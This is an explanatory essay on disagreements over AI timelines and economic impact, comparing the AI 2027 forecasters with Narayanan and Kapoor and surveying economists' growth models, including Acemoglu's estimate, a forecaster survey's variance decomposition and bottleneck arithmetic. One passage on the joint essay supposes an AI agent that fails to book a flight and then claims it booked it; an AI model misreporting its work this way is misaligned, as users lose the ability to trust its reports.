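Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that in medicine and other dangerous fields, the law limits what an aggressive firm can do. A company that sold an unapproved medical device would face the regulator before it took many customers from its rivals. The history of electrification also weakens the argument from competition, because factories electrified slowly even though their owners competed with each other. Sarma and colleagues cite Ding, who argues that power shifted between countries in past technological revolutions because of their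 institutional capacity to spread a technology widely, not because they invented it first. On that account, competition rewards countries that adopt technology well, but it doesn't supply the trained people and working institutions they need to do so.

The AI Futures Project has a second reason for giving little weight to slow adopters. Most of its case for AI's importance rests on three groups: the AI companies themselves, politicians and their staff, and the military. AI companies face little regulation and already know how to use their own models and do so, so most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe don't apply to them. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year before such contracts grow in the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so they don't address this point directly.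 In the scenario itself, however, bureaucracy and procurement rules still slow the department's use of OpenBrain's models in late 2026, which partly answers it.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the point about companies by arguing that AI affects society through deployment, so a developer could speed up its research enormously without an equal effect on anyone else. This is plausible for economic output, because transforming the economy requires accountants, builders and hospitals to work differently, and three groups of early adopters can't do that for them. It is less plausible for power, because a government with a large lead in cyberweapons could change world politics before most people's work changed. The argument from key actors therefore supports early political and military consequences more strongly than it supports a short lag before economy-wide impact.

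### A colleague that learns the job

A new employee at an accounting firm learns which clients send their papers late and which partner has to sign, so the firm doesn't need to reorganise around them. If AI could learn a job this way, a firm could give it work much as it would a new employee, and would need fewer of the changes that slowed electrification. The AI Futures Project thinks current models already have some of this advantage because they are general and in some ways resemble people. A lawyer, for example, can consult one much as she would a paralegal.

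The point applies even more to strong AGI, which Asterisk's joint essay describes as "humans in the cloud". When machines took over tasks in the past, the workers moved to other tasks, and employers had to work out what those should be. Strong AGI would by definition learn the new tasks at least as well as the workers did, so employers could give it those too.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI has to learn demanding jobs from real use, which is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. They contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that mastered chess in hours by playing against itself.

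The AI Futures Project answers that human teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. On this account, self-driving cars took so long to develop because their software was bad at learning from limited experience, an ability known as data efficiency. The group sees no reason why AI should stop improving at this, or why it should stop at the human level. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles objected that learners may already have useful reflexes, so the hours of practice understate what went into the skill. The objection weakens the driving example more than the general claim, since an AI system also brings its earlier training to a new job. But the group's reply shows only that no one has found a limit at the human level, not that developers are about to reach that level.

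An AI that learns quickly might also fail to deliver most of the potential gain if it works in an office designed for humans, much like an electric motor in a factory that kept its old shafts and belts. An AI accountant might finish an audit in an hour, but a partner might not read it until three days later.

### Letting AI handle its own introduction

People who expect short timelines argue that AI will redesign the office too. Sarma and colleagues report the argument that highly capable systems could solve their own deployment problems. OpenAI now sends engineers to its customers, and a system as good as those engineers could connect databases, rewrite procedures and train staff for thousands of customers at once. The AI Futures Project goes further and suggests that an AI company with superintelligence could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape.

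In a passage quoted in Asterisk's joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't overcome bottlenecks outside the system. They add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself recursively.

Both sides seem to be describing real parts of the problem. Much of the work of integration is technical or clerical, and there is no obvious reason a capable system couldn't do it. Other parts depend on people's permission, even if AI could prepare an excellent case for the change. For example, an audit partner has to agree not to read every audit, and the regulator has to accept accounts that no human has checked.

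In *AI 2027*, factories go up quickly because the United States and China, each persuaded by its own AI that the other is building terrible weapons, set up special zones where the usual rules don't apply. New medicines still pass through the American drug regulator, faster than ever before but at what the AI Futures Project calls an "excruciatingly slow" speed. Lifland told AXRP that a country which refused to put AI in charge of an industrial expansion like this would lose to one that did. The scenario's short lag therefore depends on a political decision as well as on the technology. With the same AI and less fear of a rival, governments might keep their rules, or add new ones in response to public anger about jobs, and the lag could last much longer.

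### What the forecasts date

After publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project added a note that 2027 was the writers' mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians were later. People often read the title as a prediction for that year, but someone can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still expect a later date if many later years also have a fair chance. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that Kokotajlo's median had moved somewhat later by publication. Shifting the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting.

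The group has since published median forecasts for two events, strong AGI and an "automated coder". The strong AGI figures come from Asterisk's joint essay. The automated coder figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), except Lifland's, which come from AI Productivity's news item about the update, *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

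| When they held it | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Thomas Larsen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| Before the April 2026 update | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |

During 2025, the group moved its dates for strong AGI later. At the start of 2026, it moved its dates for the automated coder about eighteen months earlier, partly because it switched to a newer version of METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's timelines had become slightly shorter again, and that better models and evidence had made the group somewhat more confident.

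The forecasts in the table are not all for the same milestone, so Kokotajlo's dates of 2028, 2030 and 2028 can't be read as a single forecast for AGI that moved back and forth. An automated coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That is a much narrower milestone than strong AGI. It also differs from the "superhuman coder" in *AI 2027*, which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 in April 2025, and his median for the automated coder was mid-2030 a year later. Because the milestones differ, the similar dates don't show that his view stayed the same.

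None of these forecasts covers the economy. A company could pass the test for an automated coder while still employing all its engineers, because the test depends on which of two losses the company would prefer, not on whether it has suffered either. The test also covers only one occupation in one unusual kind of firm, which excludes lawyers and nurses, for example. The dates for strong AGI concern nearly all human work, but they don't include the time that release and adoption would take. The slightly shorter timelines of August 2026 don't imply a shorter lag between capability and economic change.

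Adding the roughly eight months between the leak and the general release in *AI 2027* to the median Kokotajlo gave in November 2025 for strong AGI would put the start of the transformation in 2030 or 2031. But those months come from a single story about an arms race, and they end when the economy begins to change, not when the change is large. The other side gives no capability date to add a lag to. The AI Futures Project complains that it couldn't get Narayanan and Kapoor to say when they expect transformative AI. It could only guess at something like 50 to 100 years, based on their comparison with the gap between industrialisation and electrification.

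## How much the two sides disagree

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop where people from both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none. The participants included Larsen, from the AI Futures Project, and Kapoor, from the other side. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also attended, then drafted an account of what the camps had in common. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views, and Asterisk published it that November as the joint essay.

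### The years to 2029

Both groups thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected the world in early 2029 to be basically the same as in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. (AI's results in mathematics during 2026 have already cast doubt on the prediction about science.) They also agreed that AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet.

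Both sides doubted whether AI could reliably book a flight to Paris. A human travel agent might pick an inconvenient departure time, but wouldn't book a flight to London by accident. An AI agent might get lost in the airline's website, fail to book anything, and then say it had booked the flight. Both groups thought similar failures might persist in filing taxes and scheduling meetings, and that AI might still be unfit in 2029 for work that needs very high assurance. The AI Futures Project expected developers to fix these flaws, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the fixes to take much longer.

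Some of this agreement rests on vague wording. The two groups wrote that it was "possible" for AI to top the benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that they wouldn't be "that surprised" by a failure to book the flight. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance and someone who gives it 80% could both agree with statements like these. The AI Futures Project also said it "only barely" agreed about 2029, because Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030. He and Lifland have since moved their dates for an automated coder about eighteen months earlier, so the two sides may no longer agree about 2029.

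The workshop is still useful evidence because its participants were looking for a prediction on which the two camps would disagree. If neither camp could name one, ordinary growth and employment up to 2029 shouldn't make anyone much more confident in either camp's view.

### What each side conceded

The AI Futures Project conceded that AI is, broadly speaking, a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI becomes good enough to automate a task, the people who did it can usually move to another. Similarly, automating part of the research inside an AI company speeds it up, but not dramatically, because the whole process has to wait for some other part. A footnote adds that the AI Futures Project would expect AI to stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI if it matched top humans at many jobs long before it matched them at nearly all jobs.

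Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI would stop being a normal technology if companies built strong AGI within a decade and people put it to use, because AI could then learn any new task that displaced workers turned to. They accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. They think it could still help if strong AGI arrived more gradually, though they consider that outcome too distant to foresee or plan for.

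This concession arguably follows almost automatically from the definition of strong AGI. It also covers only strong AGI that people deploy, so someone could accept it and still expect decades to pass between the first such system and its widespread use. Narayanan and Kapoor can't easily hold that position, because they think developers can build strong AGI only through feedback from real use. Most of the delay they expect therefore has to come before strong AGI exists.

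This complicates the comparison with Ada, who expects capable AI soon and a 20-year lag. Narayanan and Kapoor resemble her when they discuss the AI of today and the near future, but on strong AGI they are closer to Ben, who expects it late. In the joint essay, they predict that humans will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Taken literally, that rules out strong AGI before about 2075. The other camp's medians in the same essay ranged from 2030 to 2035. So the two camps are at least 40 years apart on when strong AGI will arrive, but close on what would happen if people were using it by 2035.

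Most of the remaining disagreement is about how AI could get that far. The AI Futures Project expects automated AI research to get it there, more likely than not within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data, among other things, to hold that process back. The AI Futures Project also sees important evidence of how close that automation is in some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, which tests AI on machine-learning research problems. Narayanan and Kapoor give high benchmark scores much less weight.

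A reader of the essay raised an awkward intermediate case. Suppose that by 2027 AI does 60–70% of the tasks in AI research, including most of the engineering, while humans still supply the new ideas. By the reasoning in the AI Futures Project's own concession, AI would still be a normal technology, because research would have to wait for the humans. The short-timeline view therefore depends on AI taking over nearly all of the work. A rising share of automated tasks is evidence for it only if the last few tasks aren't much harder than the rest. The two camps said that they were working together on measurements that would show earlier which future was coming. (They also agreed on several policies, such as making developers disclose their safety measures.)

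### Growth forecasts and the AI they assume

Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, came to a similar conclusion about forecasts of economic growth. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," he wrote in a 2025 passage that Karger and colleagues quote. In his view, people differ mainly over how capable AI will become, rather than over its current effect on the economy, how fast it spreads, or how well it can replace human services.

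The published forecasts seem to support his view. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares 14 of them, whose estimates of the extra growth from AI range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. The lowest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, and the bank Goldman Sachs give somewhat higher figures. The two highest come from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and from GATE, a model built at Epoch AI.

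| Forecast | Assumption about AI | Effect on annual growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | It affects 4.6% of all tasks within ten years | +0.07 points (TFP) |
| Penn Wharton | It profitably automates 23% of the tasks exposed to it | +0.15 points (GDP) |
| Goldman Sachs | It does tasks of up to middling difficulty, and no physical labour | +1.5 points (labour productivity) |
| Korinek and Suh | It automates everything within 20 years | Growth reaches about 18% |
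| GATE | It can automate everything by 2034 | Growth reaches about 30% (world output) |

Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, complained that most academic forecasts effectively assume that AI will not improve. He knew of only two concrete economic forecasts that covered AGI, the two in the last rows of the table. Acemoglu and the GATE team therefore asked different questions. He asked what something like existing AI would do in ten years, while the GATE team asked what would happen if AI learned to do everything.

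But the comparison can't show what Acemoglu would predict if he assumed AGI, because each team chose an economic model as well as a level of AI, and either choice could explain its result. People who build a model also don't always believe its output. Ege Erdil, who led the work on GATE, said he didn't personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

Cunningham also reported evidence that fits his explanation less well. In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected rapid AI progress but relatively flat economic variables. He suggested that the flat forecasts might hide uncertainty about AI progress, or a split between forecasters who expected upheaval and those who didn't. Finding out would require asking the same people about growth under several levels of AI capability.

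### Asking economists to assume the AI

Karger and colleagues ran their survey between October 2025 and February 2026. They invited 4,866 experts and ended up with 69 economists and 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy). They added 38 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Individual results are based on fewer people because the team removed some inconsistent answers.

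In the survey's slow scenario for 2030, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerical worker, and it can do years' worth of research in months or even days. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table gives 10% for the economists because it shows medians, not averages.

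| Group | Probability of the rapid scenario | Annual GDP growth in 2045–2049 | The same, if progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 10% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 15% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 19% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

One extra percentage point of growth adds up over decades. The survey team calculated that the American economy of 2050 would be 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in the economists' overall forecast. That is still far from explosive growth. Even after rapid progress, the typical economist thought there was only a one in ten chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s.

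In their written explanations, the economists most often mentioned slow and uneven diffusion, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and electricity. Karger and colleagues report that some thought very capable AI might even reduce GDP if large numbers of people stopped working. The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts wrote more about scientific breakthroughs. Some of them doubted that American GDP would still be a relevant measure, or that the United States would still exist.

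### Splitting up the disagreement

Two hypothetical forecasters, Dora and Emil, agree about economics and disagree only about how likely rapid AI progress is. Both expect growth of 3.4% if AI progress is rapid and 2.4% if it isn't. Dora gives rapid progress a 10% chance, so her overall forecast is 0.1 × 3.4 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.5%. Emil gives it a 50% chance, so his is 2.9%.

Fay and Gus both give rapid AI progress a 14% chance, and both expect 2.4% growth without it. But Fay expects 3.4% growth with it, while Gus expects 15%. Fay's overall forecast is therefore about 2.5% and Gus's about 4.2%, and the gap comes entirely from their disagreement about the economic effect of rapid AI progress.

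Real forecasters disagree in both ways at once, and each of them is also unsure. Karger and colleagues separated these sources with a standard rule for splitting up variance. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and pooled the results. One can picture the pool as a lottery that draws a scenario, then a forecaster, and then a growth rate from what that forecaster expects in that scenario. If G is growth, S the scenario and F the forecaster, then

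Var(G) = E[Var(G | S, F)] + E[Var(E[G | S, F] | S)] + E[Var(E[G | S] | F)] + Var(E[E[G | S] | F]).

The table gives the four terms in the same order, for the economists' forecasts of growth in the five years to 2030.

| Source of variance | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
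| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variance is uncertainty that would remain even if every economist held the same views. Nearly all of the disagreement is about growth in a given scenario. Karger and colleagues concluded that Cunningham was wrong, at least about these respondents. They found the same pattern among AI experts and superforecasters. Disagreement about growth in a given scenario accounted for 14.3% of the variance among the AI experts and 10.8% among the superforecasters, while the other kind of disagreement accounted for 0.5% in both groups.

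### What the 0.3% depends on

The figure for disagreement about AI progress is the variance of the economists' probabilities for the rapid scenario multiplied by the square of the extra growth they expect from it. The published results imply that the probabilities have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points and that the extra growth is about 1 point. So an economist who is one standard deviation more confident in rapid progress forecasts growth only 0.08 points higher. If the economists expected 20 extra points, the same difference in confidence would raise the forecast by 1.6 points.

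Karger and colleagues give a worked example in which this happens. One imaginary forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Both expect growth of about 2% without rapid progress. Disagreement about which scenario will happen makes up 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within each scenario makes up only 3.1%. The method can therefore produce results that support Cunningham's explanation. It didn't for the real economists, largely because they expect rapid progress to add so little growth. That expectation is a view about economics, so Karger and colleagues have described their respondents correctly, but the 0.3% can't be applied to people who expect explosive growth.

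The 16.1% also needs some unpacking, since it isn't all about highly capable AI. The respondents gave full ranges only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, so the team had to infer the rest and treat the slow and moderate scenarios as one. About two-thirds of the 16.1% comes from this merged scenario, where economists may be disagreeing about immigration or trade as much as about AI. A rough calculation from the published figures shows how far each kind of disagreement spreads the economists' overall forecasts for 2030:

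| Disagreement about | Spread in overall growth forecasts (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- |
| Growth without rapid AI progress | about 0.45 points |
| Growth with rapid AI progress | about 0.13 points |
| The chance of rapid AI progress | about 0.08 points |

The last two numbers are much closer together than 16.1% and 0.3% because the variance formula squares the disagreement about a scenario before weighting it by the scenario's probability. In an overall forecast, the disagreement is multiplied by that probability first and then squared, which makes it smaller. For Fay and Gus, the formula gives a within-scenario variance of 4.7, but the variance of their overall forecasts is less than 0.7.

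Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI. The middle half of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. The economists expected growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. Raising the slow scenario's probability from 17% to 60%, and lowering the moderate scenario's by the same amount, would therefore reduce the overall growth forecast by about a quarter of a percentage point. In the decomposition, this counts as disagreement about economic effects. Correcting it would make disagreement about AI look less negligible, but wouldn't reverse the result.

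Karger and colleagues acknowledge another version of this problem. Each scenario combines several abilities, including programming, research and robotics. Two people who both assume "rapid" progress could picture different machines, one barely past the threshold and the other far beyond it. The team thinks this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the description mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robots. The problem should be worse for the forecasts to 2050, since the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 can have very different ideas about AI in 2045, and in the survey results this difference would look like a disagreement about economics.

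The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled the forecasts toward past growth rates. Measuring that effect would require running a version without the data. The AI experts saw the same history and still forecast 5.3% growth after rapid progress, so it didn't keep everyone's forecasts near past rates. The team also acknowledges that its sample may lack the most extreme views in the AI industry. Its pooled distributions cap growth at 10% a year, and Gus's figure of 15% would have been an outlier.

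The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts about AI every month, offers a partial check. In February 2026, the panel asked its members a shorter version of the questions. Its economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, twice as high as in the main survey, but their overall forecast for growth to 2030 was the same, at 2.5%. Their forecast for the rapid scenario was slightly lower, at 3.0% instead of 3.3%. They may differ from the main survey's economists in other ways, but economists with different expectations of AI seem to make similar growth forecasts. The panel's computer scientists were more optimistic about growth and forecast 5.0% in the rapid scenario.

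### Two kinds of sceptic

Cunningham and the survey team can both be right, because "sceptic" describes two different groups. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that strong AGI will come soon, but accept that using it within a decade would upend the normal course of things. Many of the economists in the survey expect fairly modest growth even if AI surpasses humans at most tasks by 2030. Someone who hears both groups forecast 2.5% growth for the next few years could easily think they hold the same view.

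Better AI should change the minds of people who doubt the capability much more than those of people who doubt its economic effects. If a company built strong AGI in 2030 and customers began to use it widely, Narayanan and Kapoor would, by their own account, have to give up their framework. An economist who had already assumed very capable AI when forecasting 3.5% growth would have little reason to change the forecast until the growth figures changed.

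In *Taking AGI Literally*, an unfinished draft, Cunningham (2026) is puzzled by people who seem to think that AGI could arrive without upheaval. He includes the economist Tyler Cowen, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and respondents to the survey in this group. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task a human can, including physical ones through a robot, and argues that standard growth models predict that such AI would have effects without precedent in human history. He isn't sure whether these people disagree with him about the consequences or mean something weaker by "AGI".

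Cunningham considers the rapid scenario "pretty close" to his own definition, which would make a 3.5% growth forecast very hard to explain. But in the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most tasks, not all of them. Both camps in the joint essay accept that people can delay the whole process as long as some tasks still need them. An economist could therefore expect 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario and also agree that strong AGI would not be normal. This defence is limited, because a scenario with superhuman researchers and robots that can help in any factory leaves rather few tasks that need people. However, the survey didn't cover strong AGI, so we can't tell from it how many economists would still predict modest growth if humans no longer did anything better than AI.

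Cunningham also reports that a few people explain the modest forecasts by saying that AGI could either raise or lower GDP. He replies that the forecasts should then have had much wider ranges, with worse bad cases. The survey supports him on the bad cases. For 2045–2049, the median economist saw only a 10% chance of growth falling below 0.4% overall, or below 1.0% after rapid AI progress. Some economists worried about unrest or mass withdrawal from work, but the typical one expected rapid progress to help growth even if things went badly.

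### Sixty-nine years between two questions

In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks, as Karger and colleagues note, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The gap between these dates can look like a direct measure of the lag.

The survey doesn't support that reading, because respondents were told to think about feasibility and not adoption in both questions. One question asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asks the same about every occupation. Since jobs consist of tasks, machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or be very close to it, so consistent answers would put the two dates near each other. Perhaps the dates differ because a researcher who reads "task" thinks of writing a report,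 and one who reads "occupation" thinks of being a surgeon.

Karger and colleagues have a better indicator of the lag, because they asked how much AI would be used at a stated level of ability. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with 24% of American work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. Even this measure is incomplete, because jobs that AI has taken over entirely have no human hours to count.

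## How much output a given AI ability produces

Economists can accept the same claims about AI and still forecast very different growth. Stanford economist Charles Jones said in the Stanford business school podcast *Our AI Future* (2026) that AI able to do everything the best software engineer can do on a computer was already here or at most five years away. Yet Jones and Tonetti's preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) includes a simulation in which the economy grows by only 2.5% a year in 2075. Other economists start from AI that can do every job and get growth of 18% or 30%.

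Part of the difference comes from how much work they think firms will hand over to AI. The rest comes from how much they think the work people still do would limit output, and for how long.

### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) made an early and much-quoted estimate of AI's effect on productivity, using data from around the time of GPT-4. He relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, which implies that a new technology raises productivity by the share of the economy it affects times the average cost saving there. This is a good approximation when the changes are small.

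Acemoglu estimated in two steps how much of the economy AI could profitably automate within ten years. An earlier study had asked GPT-4 to rate 19,265 work tasks by how much of each one AI might do. He counted a task as exposed if AI could affect more than half of it, weighted occupations by their wages, and found that 20% of American work was exposed. Another study had estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks open to computer vision within ten years. He applied that percentage to all exposed tasks and got 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the economy.

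For the cost saving, he averaged two experiments. Professionals with ChatGPT finished writing tasks 40% faster, and customer-service agents with an AI assistant resolved enquiries about 14% faster, so he assumed that AI would cut labour costs by 27%. Labour makes up 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned, which brings the overall saving to 14.4%. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives 0.0066, so TFP would be 0.66% higher after ten years than it would have been without AI. (The working paper had given 0.71%, a figure that still appears in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).)

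The table changes one of Acemoglu's numbers at a time, then all of them together. The alternative values are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Change | TFP gain over ten years |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.66% |
| 60% of work is exposed, up from 20% | 2.0% |
| AI is profitable in all exposed tasks, up from 23% | 2.9% |
| AI saves 80% of labour costs, up from 27% | 2.0% |
| All three changes | about 26% |

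The last row gives an extra 2.3% growth a year, more than the normal American rate. The method can therefore produce large effects, and Acemoglu's estimate is small because of the numbers he put into it.

The 20% depends mainly on capability, since a better model can do more tasks. The 23% reflects both the cost of AI and its adoption. People may keep doing a task because AI costs more than they do, which cheaper computing could change, or because their firm hasn't yet changed how it works. Acemoglu admitted that extending the 23% from computer vision to everything else was "not an innocuous step". A factory that wants AI to inspect its products has to install cameras and train a system on its own goods, while an accountant can start with a chatbot subscription, so the percentage may well be higher for language models. When Acemoglu raised it to 30% to allow for falling computing costs, the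 gain rose only to about 0.9%.

He also thought his main estimate might be too high, because both experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, such as diagnosing a patient's cough, it's often unclear even afterwards whether someone did well, so AI has to learn mostly by imitating people. When he assumed a much smaller saving in such tasks, his estimate fell to 0.53%. He called these assumptions speculative.

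Other economists have put different numbers into the same formula. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel read the evidence differently and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure, according to Cunningham. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) kept Acemoglu's framework but used newer studies. It treated about 40% of the economy as exposed, twice Acemoglu's share, and projected a gain of 1.5% by 2035.

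None of these calculations helps much with AI that could do most cognitive work. Acemoglu left out AI's effect on science because he thought large advances there were unlikely within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he dismissed the most important channel in a single sentence. It argues that merely making research rely more on computing could double productivity growth. Acemoglu's figure would be hard to defend even as an estimate for existing tools if experiments found much larger savings on both easy and hard tasks.

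### When some tasks still need people

Acemoglu's formula adds up the savings from each task, which becomes misleading once AI does a large part of the work. A builder with unlimited free architectural drawings still needs bricklayers. Bricklaying is then a bottleneck, a task that limits the output of the whole process because it still needs humans.

How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of one task makes total output unlimited, but if σ is below 1, every task is essential and a shortage of any one limits the total.

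Suppose σ is 0.5, and AI makes 60% of the economy's work free and unlimited while the other 40% still needs people. With this value of σ the arithmetic is simple:

1/Y = 0.6/A + 0.4/B

Y is total output, A is the amount of work done on the tasks AI can do, and B is the amount done on the rest. All three equal 1 before AI arrives. When A becomes unlimited, 0.6/A falls to zero. If the workers in the other tasks carry on as before and nobody joins them, B stays at 1, so 1/Y is 0.4 and output is 2.5 times as high. If everyone whose work AI has taken over moves into the remaining tasks, 100 people work on tasks that 40 did before, and B rises to 2.5, so 1/Y is 0.16 and output is 6.25 times as high. This assumes the newcomers are as good as the people already doing the work.

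If r is the share of work that still needs people, output rises by a factor of (1/r)^(σ/(1−σ)) if workers stay where they are and by a factor of (1/r)^(1/(1−σ)) if they move. The table includes σ = 0.3 because Jones and Tonetti use that value.

| Work that still needs people | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
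| 40% | 2.5 times | 6.25 times | 1.5 times | 3.7 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7.2 times | 720 times |
| None | No limit from labour | No limit from labour | No limit from labour | No limit from labour |

The larger numbers shouldn't be taken literally, since shortages of energy, materials or machines would stop output growing long before it rose 10,000-fold. But they show why it matters so much whether AI can do all work or only most of it. As long as any essential task needs people, output is limited, and the limit rises very steeply as AI takes over the last few tasks.

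Even AI that could do all cognitive work would leave the physical work to people. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive labour accounts for a third of GDP and calculate that, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by only 18%. That calculation holds all other work constant. If the displaced office workers all moved into physical work, the other half of human labour, a similar formula gives a rise of about 48%. That would still be a one-off gain, far from explosive growth.

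These results depend heavily on σ, and nobody has measured it directly for AI. Jones and Tonetti cite studies of how easily machines in general substitute for workers, which estimate values from about 0.3 to 0.7. They argue that the true σ between tasks should be lower still, because those studies also pick up firms switching tasks from people to machines. They also note that computing power has become vastly cheaper and more plentiful, but the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily substitute for other inputs, firms should have bought so much of it that its share of income rose.

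The history of computer prices is good evidence about machines that do a fixed set of tasks. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) says that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a human still has to decide which matrix to invert. AI that could also make that decision would remove a bottleneck, and the price history doesn't show how soon that will happen. AI's share of income would be useful to watch. If it rose steadily while the price of a given ability fell, AI would probably be spreading to new tasks, or substituting for people more easily than computers did.

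### From a higher level to faster growth

The table shows the total rise in output, but the growth rate depends on how long that rise takes. A 6.25-fold increase means growth of about 9.6% a year over 20 years, or about 3.7% a year over 50. Two economists who agree about what AI can do and about bottlenecks could therefore still disagree about whether growth will be explosive.

In one set of simulations in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that full automation would eventually multiply the world's output by 100. Output would grow about 26% a year if that took 20 years, and under 5% a year if it took a century. They argue that the gain would arrive slowly only if the hardest tasks needed many orders of magnitude more computing power than the easiest. They think such a gap is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because automating the last tasks removes the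 last bottlenecks.

Korinek and Suh built a model around this gap between easy and hard tasks in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity, roughly the computing power that AI needs to do them, and let the complexity that AI can handle grow exponentially. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that their scenarios differ mainly in how complexity is distributed across tasks. If there is a hardest task, AI can eventually do every task. In their baseline AGI scenario this takes 20 years, growth rises to about 18% a year, and wages fall by around 85%. If there is always a more complex task, AI never automates them all.

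Acemoglu notes that GDP in this baseline roughly doubles over the first ten years, or about 7% growth a year, so most of the acceleration to 18% must come later. The result depends on the assumption that human work has an upper limit of difficulty and that AI will reach it in 20 years. Korinek and Suh took the 20 years from Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI was 5 to 20 years away, so their model isn't independent evidence for that timeline.

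AI Frontiers proposes wages as a test. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and teachers' pay holds up, AI is taking the easy tasks and leaving the hard ones. If wage gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining could explain, AI is moving on to harder tasks. The first result would offer only limited reassurance, because in Korinek and Suh's model labour stays scarce until automation passes a threshold, and wages collapse only after that. In that model, bottleneck work would stay well paid until quite late, even if AI was eventually going to take it over.

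*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model, gives even faster growth. It links investment in computing to AI's abilities, and those abilities to output, which pays for more investment. Growth reaches about 30% a year, and Cunningham reports that under some settings it passes 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. The bottleneck argument allows a short burst of very fast growth if AI automates a modest share of work very quickly. At σ = 0.5, moving everyone out of 30% of tasks roughly doubles output, and an economy that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year.

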